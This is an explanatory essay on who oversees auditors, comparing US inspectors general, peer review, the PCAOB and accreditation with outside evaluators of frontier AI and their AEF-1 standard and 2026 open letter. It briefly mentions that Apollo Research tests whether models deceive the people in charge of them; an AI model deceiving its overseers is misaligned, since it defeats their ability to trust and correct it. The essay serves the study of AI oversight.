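# Who oversees the auditors? Accountability of government watchdogs and of independent evaluators of frontier AI

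## What auditors do and why someone must check them

An auditor is a person or body outside the line of command of an organisation that examines it and reports the findings to others. Governments, companies and charities all have auditors, largely because the people who depend on an organisation (taxpayers, shareholders, users) cannot inspect it themselves, and its managers have an interest in how an inspection turns out. These people rely on the auditor instead, but they are usually no better placed to check whether the auditor works well and honestly. Who should check auditors, and with what powers, is an old question in public administration. It now also applies to the outside bodies that test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time.

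In everyday political speech, "accountability" covers almost any kind of good conduct. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a minister, a court, a parliament or a professional association, and it need not be the actor's employer. Consequences range from fines and dismissal to a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency alone doesn't meet his definition either, because an auditor can publish every report it writes without anyone in particular being responsible for scrutinising them.

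Auditors fail through incompetence, through leniency towards the auditee (the agency or company under audit), and through misuse of their powers or access. An incompetent auditor misses problems that a competent one would find, perhaps because its staff do not understand the system they are auditing. A lenient auditor finds a problem but plays it down or leaves it out of the report, because the auditee is paying for the audit or because the staff hope to work there one day. Misuse includes an investigator using a subpoena against a personal enemy, or an AI evaluator passing details of an unreleased model to a competitor.

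These failures call for different overseers. Spotting incompetence takes expertise, which mostly other auditors have. But other auditors may judge leniency poorly if they face the same pressures, and misuse calls for someone who can investigate and punish. This is the basic case for layered accountability, in which several overseers with different powers and interests watch the same auditor.

### Inspectors general

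Most large US federal agencies have an inspector general, who heads an independent office inside the agency that audits its programmes and investigates fraud and misconduct. Congress created one at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare in 1976, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement and weak internal audit units there. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the model to twelve large departments and agencies. The Senate committee that reported on the bill explained that a manager who supervises the people auditing his own programmes has a conflict of interest.

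As of July 2026, there were 70 statutory inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The President appoints 35 of them with the Senate's consent, mostly in Cabinet departments and larger agencies. Agency heads appoint the other 35, mostly in smaller bodies such as boards and commissions. All must be chosen without regard to party, for their integrity and proven ability in a relevant field such as auditing or law. Whoever appoints an inspector general can also remove them, but in most cases must first notify Congress and give reasons.

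Congress gives the presidential appointees their own budget accounts. The others get their money as part of the agency's appropriation, where it is somewhat easier to divert.

An inspector general can demand a good deal. The usual powers include direct access to the agency's records, subpoenas, interviews under oath and control over hiring. The relationship with the agency head is peculiar, though. Under the U.S. Code's *Establishment and purpose of Offices of Inspector General* and the section that follows it, the inspector general works under the "general supervision" of the agency head, who nevertheless may not stop an audit, an investigation or a subpoena. (A few heads, among them the Secretary of Defense and the director of the CIA, can block particular inquiries if they notify Congress.)

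Twice a year, the inspector general sends a summary of the office's work to the agency head, who has 30 days to forward it to the congressional committees and may add comments but not change it. The agency head has only seven days to forward a report of a serious or flagrant problem. The inspector general also posts finished audit reports on the office's website within three days of the agency receiving them. The agency therefore lacks editorial control, the power to decide what an audit report says and whether it is published.

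The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Oversight of Offices of Inspector General* (2023) describes a drawback of this independence. Senior officials supervise an inspector general so lightly that they are badly placed to notice and fix problems inside the office. Congress has instead given that oversight to other inspectors general, who review one another's methods and sit on an Integrity Committee that handles misconduct allegations; to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body; and to its own committees.

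The case of Laura Wertheimer, inspector general of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, shows that one party can judge an official's conduct while another decides the consequences, as Bovens allows. In April 2021, after investigating allegations of misconduct against her, the Integrity Committee advised President Biden to consider discipline up to removal. Biden had not removed her when she resigned that July.

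### Evaluators of frontier AI

An AI evaluator is an outside body that tests frontier models or examines their developer's safety practices. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all began as non-profit research organisations. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, Apollo Research for testing whether models deceive the people in charge of them, and Transluce for building tools to analyse what models do. Commercial firms sell related services such as security testing. Some governments run their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government's science and technology department. None of the bodies named here can compel a developer to hand over documents.

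What they see therefore depends on the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. A developer that gives more access typically does so under a custom contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what comes out. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who helped write the paper, are well placed to know such arrangements, though evaluators also stand to gain if demand for audits grows.

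The paper grades audits on four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest level. It treats the top two levels as out of reach for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

| | Inspectors general | Non-profit and commercial AI evaluators | State AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
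| Who appoints | The President with Senate consent, or the agency head | The evaluator's board or owners choose its leaders; the developer decides whom to let in | The government |
| Who pays | Congress, through a separate account or within the agency's budget | Donors or clients, who may include the developer | Taxpayers |
| Who grants access | Congress, by statute | The developer, usually by contract | Largely the developer, by agreement |
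| Who can dismiss | The President or the agency head, usually after notice to Congress | The developer can end the engagement or offer no other | The government; the developer can also withhold further access |
| Who reviews the work | Other inspectors general, GAO, Congress | No body with that specific duty | Ministers and parliament, as for other public bodies |

Private evaluators are in an odd position under Bovens's definition, because the party best able to question an evaluator, judge its answers and penalise it is the developer it audits. Users, journalists and other researchers can criticise a published evaluation, but the evaluator does not have to reply. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a poor auditor's accreditation, meaning its formal recognition as competent and independent.

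### The regress problem

That proposal raises the question of who would check the auditor of auditors. The Roman poet Juvenal asked the same about the guards whom husbands set over their wives. Some five centuries earlier, a speaker in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) discussed both in his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* If every guard needs another guard, the series never ends, and there are not enough guards to fill it. Having each guard watch several others only delays the shortage, so enforcing any rule looks impossible.

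Hurwicz thought this too gloomy, because in everyday life many rules do hold reasonably well. He offered several ways the series can stop. Some people follow the rules because they believe in them, and a few of these people have enough power or standing to discourage misconduct below them. He called these few "intervenors", gave honest judges as his example, and conceded that they may be rare.

Elections are another way to end the chain of guards watching guards. Suppose the guards and their supervisors are both corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. The voters, whom the guards were supposed to protect, can vote the supervisors out, so the supervisors have a reason to make the guards behave. The voters need no guard of their own because they are the ones who suffer when the system fails.

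Ambition can also lead officials to police other officials. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that ended in arrests. The operation advanced the judicial officials' careers and protected them from blame.

He concluded only that an endless series of dishonest guards is logically possible but not inevitable, and that whether a given rule can be enforced depends on the people in the society and what they want. He cited Prohibition as a rule that nobody managed to enforce. The electoral answer works better for some auditors than for others. Voters can influence an inspector general through Congress and the President, at least in principle. They can influence a private AI evaluator only if a legislature first decides to regulate it, and many of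 the people whom a frontier model might harm live in other countries and have no vote in the matter.

Hurwicz also described a circular arrangement. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so three guards are enough for every guard to be watched. His condition was that watching must actually produce honesty. Three guards could watch one another in this way and still agree to split the treasure.

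The contrast between a chain and a circle of guardians is central to *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice* (2006), by the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite. In a chain, only a higher guardian can correct a corrupt one, so nobody can correct the guardian at the top. Braithwaite thought this was where corruption in police departments and whole states tends to start. In a circle, each guardian can check every other. He was writing about restorative justice, in which victims, offenders and their families meet to settle how to repair a harm. A prosecutor might check an abusive meeting, while a court, the press or a human rights organisation might check the prosecutor.

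Braithwaite thought a circle was not enough, because people who deliberate face to face are prone to groupthink. Each group also needs a check from a separate source of power. An earlier article (Braithwaite 1997) extended the idea of separated powers from the state to private business. It would have to apply there to help with AI developers and most of their evaluators.

*On Accountability and Hierarchy*, by the political scientists Bendor and Swistak (2024), proves that if an organisation is finite and everyone in it is reviewed by someone else, the chain of reviewers must form a cycle somewhere. Because everyone has a reviewer, we can go from any member to that member's reviewer, then to the reviewer's reviewer, and so on without end. Because the membership is finite, we must eventually return to someone we have already visited, which completes a cycle. An organisation with infinitely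 many members could avoid a cycle, since member 2 could review member 1, member 3 could review member 2, and so on for ever. So could an organisation with a perfect being at the top who needs no review. Believers could reconcile monarchy with accountability in this way, since they held that the king answered to God.

The theorem requires very little of the loop. Two audit offices that review only each other would satisfy it. Bendor and Swistak get a stronger result by requiring every group, as well as every individual, to answer to somebody outside it. A closed pair fails this test. To pass, a path of review has to run from every member to every other, a structure they regard as the essence of democracy.

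However, the model does not account for the quality of a review, and the paper's further results make this problem worse. Where people specialise, universal accountability means that non-specialists review some of the specialists. In AI evaluation, legislators and judges could easily end up assessing work that only a few researchers can follow in detail.

The US government has oversight loops of this kind. GAO writes the audit standards that inspectors general follow and can review their offices, and GAO has its own inspector general. Congress relies on inspectors general to find problems in the agencies, oversees those inspectors general, and answers to voters. In the shortest existing loop for private AI evaluators, the evaluator and the developer check each other.

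### How much checking is enough

Overseers can keep auditors honest without catching every bad audit. Hurwicz defined successful enforcement as making it less attractive to break the rules than to keep them. Suppose an auditor gains 100 from a lenient report, perhaps through repeat business, and loses 1,000 if caught. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the expected loss is 1,000 × *p*, so the auditor does better by being honest when *p* is above 10%.

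The threshold depends on how often auditors who are caught are penalized and on how much a lenient report is worth to them. If only half of those caught suffer the penalty, the chance of detection has to exceed 20%. If the penalty always follows but the lenient report is worth 500 because a large client depends on it, the chance has to exceed 50%. Hurwicz added that a normally law-abiding player may no longer benefit from honesty when everyone else is cheating. This fits a competitive market for audits rather well, since a strict auditor whose rivals are all lenient risks losing its clients.

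The calculation applies to leniency and deliberate misuse but much less to incompetence, because an auditor that does not know it has missed something has no choice to weigh. A penalty may still push it to hire better staff. The remedy for honest error is additional reviewers, whose value depends on whether they miss the same things.

If three layers of oversight each miss one bad audit in five, and they fail independently, all three miss the same bad audit with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 in 1,000. If a shared cause makes all three fail together in one case in ten, and the other cases work as before, the probability rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 107 in 1,000. That is thirteen times as many missed audits, nearly all of them due to the shared cause. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality that fails in the same cases would only reduce the number to about 101. Keeping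 three layers and halving the frequency of the shared cause would reduce it to about 58.

The layers of checking in AI evaluation could all fail for the same reason. They may all rely on the same documents from the developer, hire from the same small professional circle, or lack access to the same internal systems.

Even with the shared cause, the three layers catch about 89% of bad audits, far above the 10% needed to deter the lenient auditor in the first example. But that auditor could not tell in advance which cases its overseers would miss. An auditor that can tell, because it has seen which records the developer withholds from everyone else, has no chance of being caught in those cases, so no penalty can deter it there.

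## The view that auditors should be checked by their peers

People who want auditors to oversee one another usually argue first that auditors have the expertise to do it. Suppose an inspector general reports that a benefits programme makes few improper payments. To judge that audit, someone has to read the working papers (the records of what the auditors tested and how) and check whether the sample was large enough and whether the team accepted the agency's figures too readily. A legislator could find the published report persuasive and notice neither problem. Another auditor has faced the same choices on other programmes and knows where people cut corners when an audit runs late.

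Peer oversight can also limit politicians' influence over auditors. The Congressional Research Service observed that when a President removes an inspector general, attention tends to go to the independence of inspectors general and not to the reason for the removal. A finding by other inspectors general gives outsiders evidence about that reason. In May 2023, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, told Congress that it was placing its longtime inspector general, A. Roy Lavik, on non-duty status. The Integrity Committee had already found "substantial misconduct" by Lavik, including the wrongful disclosure of whistleblowers' identities. Without such a finding, an agency that sidelines its own watchdog would normally look as if it had something to hide. Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, suggested in *Oversight of Inspectors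 General* (2023) that the committee's report might help Congress assess whether the agency's response undermined the inspector general's independence.

Auditors also have a selfish reason to be strict with their peers, because when one inspector general misbehaves, every agency finds it easier to dismiss an awkward report. This incentive is weaker in a larger profession, where the damage is spread across more people. Suppose a scandal in one office would reduce the credibility of the 70 inspectors general by 700 units in total, or 10 each. A reviewer who could prevent the scandal with a harsh report, but would lose 20 units from soured relationships, does better by staying quiet. If there were only seven inspectors general, each would lose 100, and the reviewer would do better to write the report. Frontier AI still has few established evaluators, so it looks more like the smaller profession.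 But in a small field, it is hard to find a reviewer who has never worked with the people under review.

### How one audit office reviews another

In government auditing, peer review means that one audit office periodically examines another's methods and a sample of its work. Reviewers compare the office with a written standard rather than with their own habits. Inspectors general must follow the GAO standards known as the Yellow Book, which cover auditors' independence and training, audit planning, the evidence behind findings and the records an office must keep. GAO, rather than the inspectors general, writes these standards, though it consults practitioners when it revises them.

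An office that works under the Yellow Book must have an outside review at least every three years. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), the statutory council of federal inspectors general, organises these reviews among its members. It generally avoids pairing two offices to review each other, which would create the closed pair that fails Bendor and Swistak's stricter test.

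The reviewing office sends a team whose members must know the standards and be independent of the office under review. The team studies that office's written policies, internal checks on its work, training records and previous peer review to judge where mistakes are most likely. It then picks some recent audits that represent the range of the office's work, with more weight on the risky ones, reads the files and interviews staff. The team does not repeat any audit. In the benefits programme example, it would check whether the evidence on file supports the finding, but would not recount the payments.

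Because reviewers read only a few files, they are much more likely to find a flaw in an office's system than a single bad audit. If an office has completed 40 audits and reviewers choose six at random, they have a 15% chance of choosing the only seriously defective one. If four are defective, they have about a 49% chance of choosing at least one. Choosing riskier audits improves these odds if the reviewers have guessed correctly where the risks are. But if nobody senior in the office ever checks the evidence behind a finding, the reviewers should see that gap in every file they open.

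The rating accordingly applies to the office's quality system and not to its individual audits:

- An office gets a "pass" if its system is well designed and its staff follow it closely enough to give reasonable assurance that audits meet the standards.
- It gets a "pass with deficiencies" if that is true except for particular weaknesses, which the reviewers describe.
- It gets a "fail" if the weaknesses are so significant that the system as a whole gives no such assurance.

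The office can respond in writing before the report is final, and it must make the final report public. Inspectors general also include peer review results in their twice-yearly reports to Congress, along with any recommendations they have not yet carried out. The next team of reviewers follows up on those recommendations.

CIGIE cannot close an office that fails a peer review. Congress can hold a hearing or change the office's budget, and GAO can review for itself whether the office complies with the standards. The agency the office audits may be the first to use a bad rating, because it can easily cite the rating in reply to the office's next critical report.

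### A complaint against an inspector general

A review of audit files is unlikely to reveal that an inspector general bullies staff or leaks the names of whistleblowers. Complaints about such conduct go to CIGIE's Integrity Committee. As of May 2023, four of its six members were fellow inspectors general appointed by CIGIE's chair. The other two, CIGIE's member from the FBI and the director of the Office of Government Ethics, came from outside the profession. The committee takes its legal advice from the Justice Department.

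Anyone can email the committee a complaint about an inspector general. An inspector general's office must refer allegations against its head or senior staff to the committee if no other executive agency has jurisdiction and the office's own investigation could not be objective or could not appear objective. The time limits below are the ones the Congressional Research Service described in 2023.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Days since the complaint |
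|---|---|---|---|
| Decide where the complaint should go | Representatives of the Justice Department, the Office of Special Counsel and the Integrity Committee | 7 days | 7 |
| Decide whether to investigate | The Integrity Committee | 30 days | 37 |
| Investigate | The committee's chair, using staff from other inspectors general | 150 days | 187 |
| Review the findings and send them on with recommendations | The Integrity Committee | 30 days | 217 |

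The Office of Special Counsel, which takes part in the first step, is an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers and handles complaints about personnel practices. The three representatives can send one complaint to more than one place, so prosecutors might look at a possible crime while the committee looks at misconduct that breaks no criminal law. Until 2015, the committee stopped its own inquiry whenever the Justice Department took up an allegation.

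If the committee decides to investigate, its chair must ensure that the investigation is thorough, timely and in line with CIGIE's quality standards for investigations. The committee has no permanent investigators, so inspectors general lend it their staff. If the office under investigation has more than 50 employees, the investigators must come largely from offices of similar size. Otherwise, a small office might have to investigate a much more powerful one.

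The process can take longer than 217 days. The committee can give itself another 30 days to decide whether to investigate, provided it notifies Congress. An investigation that passes the 150-day limit continues, but the chair must notify the relevant congressional committees and brief them every 30 days.

The final report goes to the chair of CIGIE, to the relevant congressional committees and to whoever appointed the inspector general. As in the Wertheimer case, the committee can recommend discipline but cannot impose it.

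Congress wanted deadlines because earlier cases had dragged on. *Oversight of the Inspector General Community*, a 2015 Congressional Research Service report, describes one at the National Archives. Starting in June 2012, CIGIE received numerous allegations against the Archives' inspector general, including that he had made racial and sexual remarks about employees. More than a year passed before the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation agreed to investigate for the committee. His office confirmed that the Archives' inspector general had made inappropriate comments but could not substantiate a claim that he had ignored professional standards. The committee adopted the findings in May 2014. The Archives' inspector general was on paid leave during the investigation and left only in August, when a newspaper obtained the report. Senator Charles Grassley complained that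 long periods of leave could amount to removing an inspector general without saying so.

At that time, the FBI's representative chaired the committee by law. Members of Congress worried about the delays and secrecy, and the Congressional Research Service raised the possibility of GAO taking over so that inspectors general would no longer judge their colleagues. Congress instead moved the committee closer to the peer model. By 2023, its members chose their chair from among the four inspectors general. To balance this, Congress gave itself more information about the committee's work.

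That information is needed mostly for the complaints that the committee dismisses. In the 2014 fiscal year, the committee received 72 allegations and judged 37 of them to be outside its remit. Of the remaining 35, it closed 30 after review, sent four for investigation and had one pending. These figures are equally consistent with many baseless complaints and with a profession that protects its members. Since 2023, CIGIE has had to give Congress specific information twice a year about allegations that the committee closes without referral. If a complaint came from a member of Congress, the committee must also explain within 60 days how it evaluated the complaint.

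### Reviews across borders

GAO is hard to fit into a domestic system of peer review because any inspector general who reviewed it would be judging an organisation that may later judge them. GAO therefore invites auditors from other countries. Canada's Office of the Auditor General led the first international team to review GAO's performance audits, which examine how well government programmes work. In 2005, that team gave GAO's quality system a favourable opinion and suggested improvements. Foreign teams have reviewed GAO again since then.

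The International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), to which most national audit offices belong, publishes guidance on how to run peer reviews. The reviews are voluntary, and an office that wants one asks one or more foreign counterparts to do it. The parties sign a memorandum that sets the scope, the reviewers' access to files, the costs and the treatment of confidential material. The review may cover the whole office or one part of its work. The reviewers compare the office's practice with international standards and its own rules, discuss a draft with its managers and deliver a report. The office normally decides whether to publish it.

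Foreign auditors do not owe their budgets or appointments to the government whose audit office they review. That removes one reason why domestic overseers might all fail together. But foreign auditors may know less about local law, and an office that chooses its own reviewers can choose friendly ones. An office with serious problems can also decline to invite anyone.

State institutes that evaluate AI have an international body too, but it does not review its members in this way. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES (2026), was formed in November 2024 and includes nine countries and the European Union. In July 2026, it issued guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests. Institutes have also held joint testing exercises, in which one institute may notice that another's results look odd. These exercises are useful, but they check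 only the tests, while INTOSAI reviewers also examine an audit office's staff, procedures and independence.

### A standard written by evaluators

Private AI evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described as an industry group, published a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Its first listed author is Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the Forum. The other authors include Charles Foster of METR and Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

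AEF-1 sets conditions on independence, access and transparency. Section 2.2 bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest clearly. A checklist turns these conditions into questions, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR published its answers with a report on frontier AI risks in May 2026. Transluce and SecureBio were also early adopters.

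Access is harder to verify from outside. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to study twelve evaluation projects, including several in Africa. The contracts between evaluators and developers were confidential, so both access and independence had to be inferred from public signs. Readers can use a checklist to see what an evaluator claims about its access, but they cannot compare the claim with the contract.

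Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the fullest public criticism of the standard in a blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He objects that the employment question applies only to people who hold both jobs at once, so an evaluator who left the developer last month, or has an offer from it, can truthfully answer "no". His examples include an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic while helping to assess it, and a METR employee who had recently left OpenAI and worked on a report that covered OpenAI. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

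He also points out that section 2.2 restricts control by the developer under evaluation but not by its rivals. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded evaluators. These evaluators work inside an AI company for a period, with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar the arrangement on that ground. US heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing clinical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a company whose product competes with one under discussion can join the debate but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

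Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic, and some of the gaps he identifies are narrower than he suggests. The general duty in section 2.4 could well cover a job offer, even though no question on the checklist mentions one. He links to METR's own disclosures about the evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic, so METR appears to have volunteered that information. But a general duty leaves evaluators to decide which of their interests are relevant. In government auditing, a reviewer from another office would examine that decision.

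His criticism also weakens the argument from expertise. He found almost nothing in AEF-1's 39 references about other fields' long experience with conflicts of interest. People who know how to test AI models may not know how a job offer or a donor's shares can influence a report. Medical editors and financial regulators probably know more about that, and a system run only by evaluators would leave them out.

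AEF-1 is voluntary, and no organisation appears to enforce it. An evaluator that ignored the standard, or gave false answers on the checklist, would risk embarrassment if someone noticed. The Forum seems to agree that this is not enough. In September 2026, it published an open letter asking for such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced".

### The open letter of September 2026

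The letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared on 18 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. The signatories, who signed in a personal capacity, included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and senior staff of Transluce, METR and other evaluators. They want all frontier AI companies to accept embedded evaluators on five conditions:

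1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. A frontier AI company should not own or govern them, have "other significant commercial business" with them, or make their pay depend on their findings.
2. Each company should take in several evaluators with different expertise and let them publicise disagreements, both with one another and with the company's staff.
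3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings. Companies should keep confidentiality agreements narrow, let evaluators speak directly to the board, and redact reports only for limited purposes and within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions.
5. Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

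News reports have described a letter from more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators in favour of standards for their field. This is almost certainly the open letter against evaluators having other business with the companies they assess. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* gave the figure of more than 200 without naming the letter, but the letter it described dates from the same month and makes the same demands: full editorial control, disclosure and mitigation of conflicts, several groups of evaluators, and access equal to that of the company's own safety staff. It mentioned that a former OpenAI whistleblower had signed, and the Forum's list includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised it publicly. The Forum's page gives the number of signatories only as "100+", which is compatible with more than 200.

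The rule on other business is stricter than the parts of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman quotes. It would stop a firm from assessing a developer's safety while selling that developer a large volume of training data, for example. But because the rule covers only "other" business, the developer could still pay for the evaluation itself, and the letter does not define "significant". The rule also does not clearly cover an evaluator that hopes for business from the developer later.

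Most of the conditions bind the developers, and none requires anyone to examine an evaluator's work. The second condition comes closest, because two evaluators who study the same model can find mistakes in each other's conclusions. But they would do so only where their work overlaps, and both might have relied on the same incomplete information from the developer.

### What AI evaluators still lack

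Government auditors can check one another's work against the Yellow Book. AI evaluators have AEF-1, which mainly concerns the conditions under which they work, and the network's guidance on automated tests, but they agree much less on what a competent evaluation of a frontier model looks like. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people had yet to work out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that evaluations were getting less accurate as systems became more complex. A peer reviewer today could tell whether an evaluator had disclosed a shareholding, but might struggle to judge whether its tests for deception were good enough, since another expert could reasonably have designed them differently.

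Evaluators also have no duty to undergo a review and no equivalent of CIGIE to organise one. They could begin with voluntary reviews on the INTOSAI model, but they compete with one another for access, funding and staff, whereas an inspector general cannot lose its agency to another inspector general. A reviewer might be harsh on a rival to take its place at a developer, or lenient because the rival will review it next year. A third party, perhaps a university or a state institute, would probably have to choose the reviewers and approve the final rating.

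Peer reviewers would then need access to evaluators' files. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. But the sort of review that inspectors general carry out also depends on working papers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses security measures such as company-managed devices, escorted access and logs of everything an evaluator does, and warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. If those notes never leave the developer's computers, a peer reviewer would need the developer's permission to read them.

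Peer review has an advantage over publication here, because other evaluators with suitable security clearance could read in confidence the details that are too dangerous to publish. Canada's AI safety institute, in a post that the AI Security Institute summarised, argued that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. A contract could name the reviewers in advance and let them see an evaluator's complete file, just as the memorandum for an INTOSAI review settles access before the reviewers arrive.

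AI evaluators have no Integrity Committee either. If a manager softens a finding to please a developer, or passes on details of an unreleased model, no committee of other evaluators has a duty to investigate. The Forum could create one for its members and make a review every three years a condition of membership. But it would lack the legal powers behind the federal system, which requires inspectors general to follow a common standard and the committee to report to someone who can discipline or dismiss the person at fault. The Forum could at most expel a member, and the expelled evaluator could still work for any developer willing to give it access.

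## The view that a public body should license and inspect auditors

Expulsion from a professional forum is a weak threat, and people who favour public licensing think only a law can create a stronger one. They want a separate body to set standards for auditors, read their files with or without their consent, and withdraw the right to audit. They do not expect the people closest to a lenient audit to report it, because the auditee benefits from the leniency and other auditors may not want to offend a future reviewer or subcontractor.

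AI evaluators also need developers to give them access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly who wrote one of the state's new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had admitted to her that they were cautious because they wanted the companies to give them access again. A second evaluator reviewing the first one's work would feel the same pressure, and might agree about what to leave out. A public inspector with a legal right to see the file would not need the developer's goodwill.

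The right to audit is also worth far more to an auditor than any single contract. In the earlier example, an auditor gained 100 from a lenient report and lost 1,000 if caught, so a 10% chance of detection was enough to deter it. Suppose it would also lose its licence, and with it 5,000 in future fees from other clients. Its total loss would then be 6,000, and a chance of about 1.7% would be enough. An inspectorate that read one audit in twenty and recognised half of the bad ones would exceed that, catching 2.5% of bad audits. This works only if the auditor believes the inspectorate would take its licence away.

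### How the United States inspects company auditors

The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of US listed companies. Congress created it in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after false accounts came to light at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Arthur Andersen had audited both. At that time, the large accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte finished a favourable review of Andersen just as Enron was collapsing.

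The PCAOB is a non-profit corporation, not a government agency, so it can pay more than the civil service and hire experienced auditors. Listed companies fund most of its work through a compulsory fee that rises with their market value. The fee does not depend on which auditor a company uses or what the inspectors find.

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. It submits information about its clients and quality controls, and agrees to hand over documents and give testimony when the board asks. This consent is probably the most useful part of registration, because inspectors do not have to negotiate for working papers and a firm that refuses to provide them can lose its registration.

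Inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. They choose some audits for their apparent risk and others at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. In each audit they concentrate on the difficult parts, such as how the auditors checked a bank's estimate of its losses on bad loans. They read the working papers and question the team. They judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion when they signed it, so an audit can fail even if the company's accounts later prove to be right.

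The PCAOB publishes only part of what it finds. The public part of an inspection report describes audits that lacked sufficient evidence, but it does not name the companies audited. Criticism of the audit firm's quality controls stays private for 12 months, and remains private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction. This gives the firm a strong reason to fix them, but investors don't learn about them in the meantime. In 2011, the board published criticisms of Deloitte's quality controls from a 2007 inspection because it thought Deloitte had not done enough to address them.

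A poor inspection report carries no penalty by itself, but if the board suspects that an auditor broke the rules, its enforcement staff can open an investigation. The board can then censure or fine the firm, bar individuals from the profession, or suspend or revoke the firm's registration. Disciplinary hearings are normally secret, so the firm's clients may not hear of a serious case until it is over.

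The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets, oversees the PCAOB. It appoints and can remove the five board members, approves the board's budget and standards, and can reduce or cancel a sanction. Only two of the five members may be present or former certified accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority. The SEC answers to Congress and has an inspector general, whose office other inspectors general review. Oversight of company auditors therefore leads back to the existing system in which government watchdogs review one another. These layers of oversight do not show whether the inspections improve audits, which requires separate evidence. The SEC's power over the board can also expose the inspectors to political pressure.

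### Accreditation and its foreign checkers

Many other industries rely on accreditation, which gives auditors an official overseer without a special law for each profession. Suppose a British company wants a certificate that it handles information securely. It hires a certification firm to audit it and issue the certificate. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national accreditation body, checks that the certification firm is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies from other countries check UKAS.

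The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write the standards for each level. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, forbids them to sell certification or consultancy, since they would then compete with the firms they judge or judge their own advice. Their assessors read a certification firm's procedures, check the qualifications of its staff, and observe some of its audits at clients' sites. An accreditation covers a stated kind of work, and the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw it.

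Regional associations of accreditation bodies organise the foreign checks. In Europe, a team from several countries evaluates each national body against ISO/IEC 17011, usually every four years. If the body passes, the others recognise its accreditations, so a certificate from one country is accepted in the rest. A body that loses this recognition becomes much less useful to certification firms with clients abroad.

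The top level of the accreditation chain therefore relies on peer review, much like the foreign reviews of national audit offices, except that these evaluators know they will soon be evaluated themselves. The lower levels vary by country. European Union law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, which must be non-profit and may not compete with the others. In the United States, several private accreditation bodies work in some of the same fields, so a certification firm that finds one too strict may be able to switch to another.

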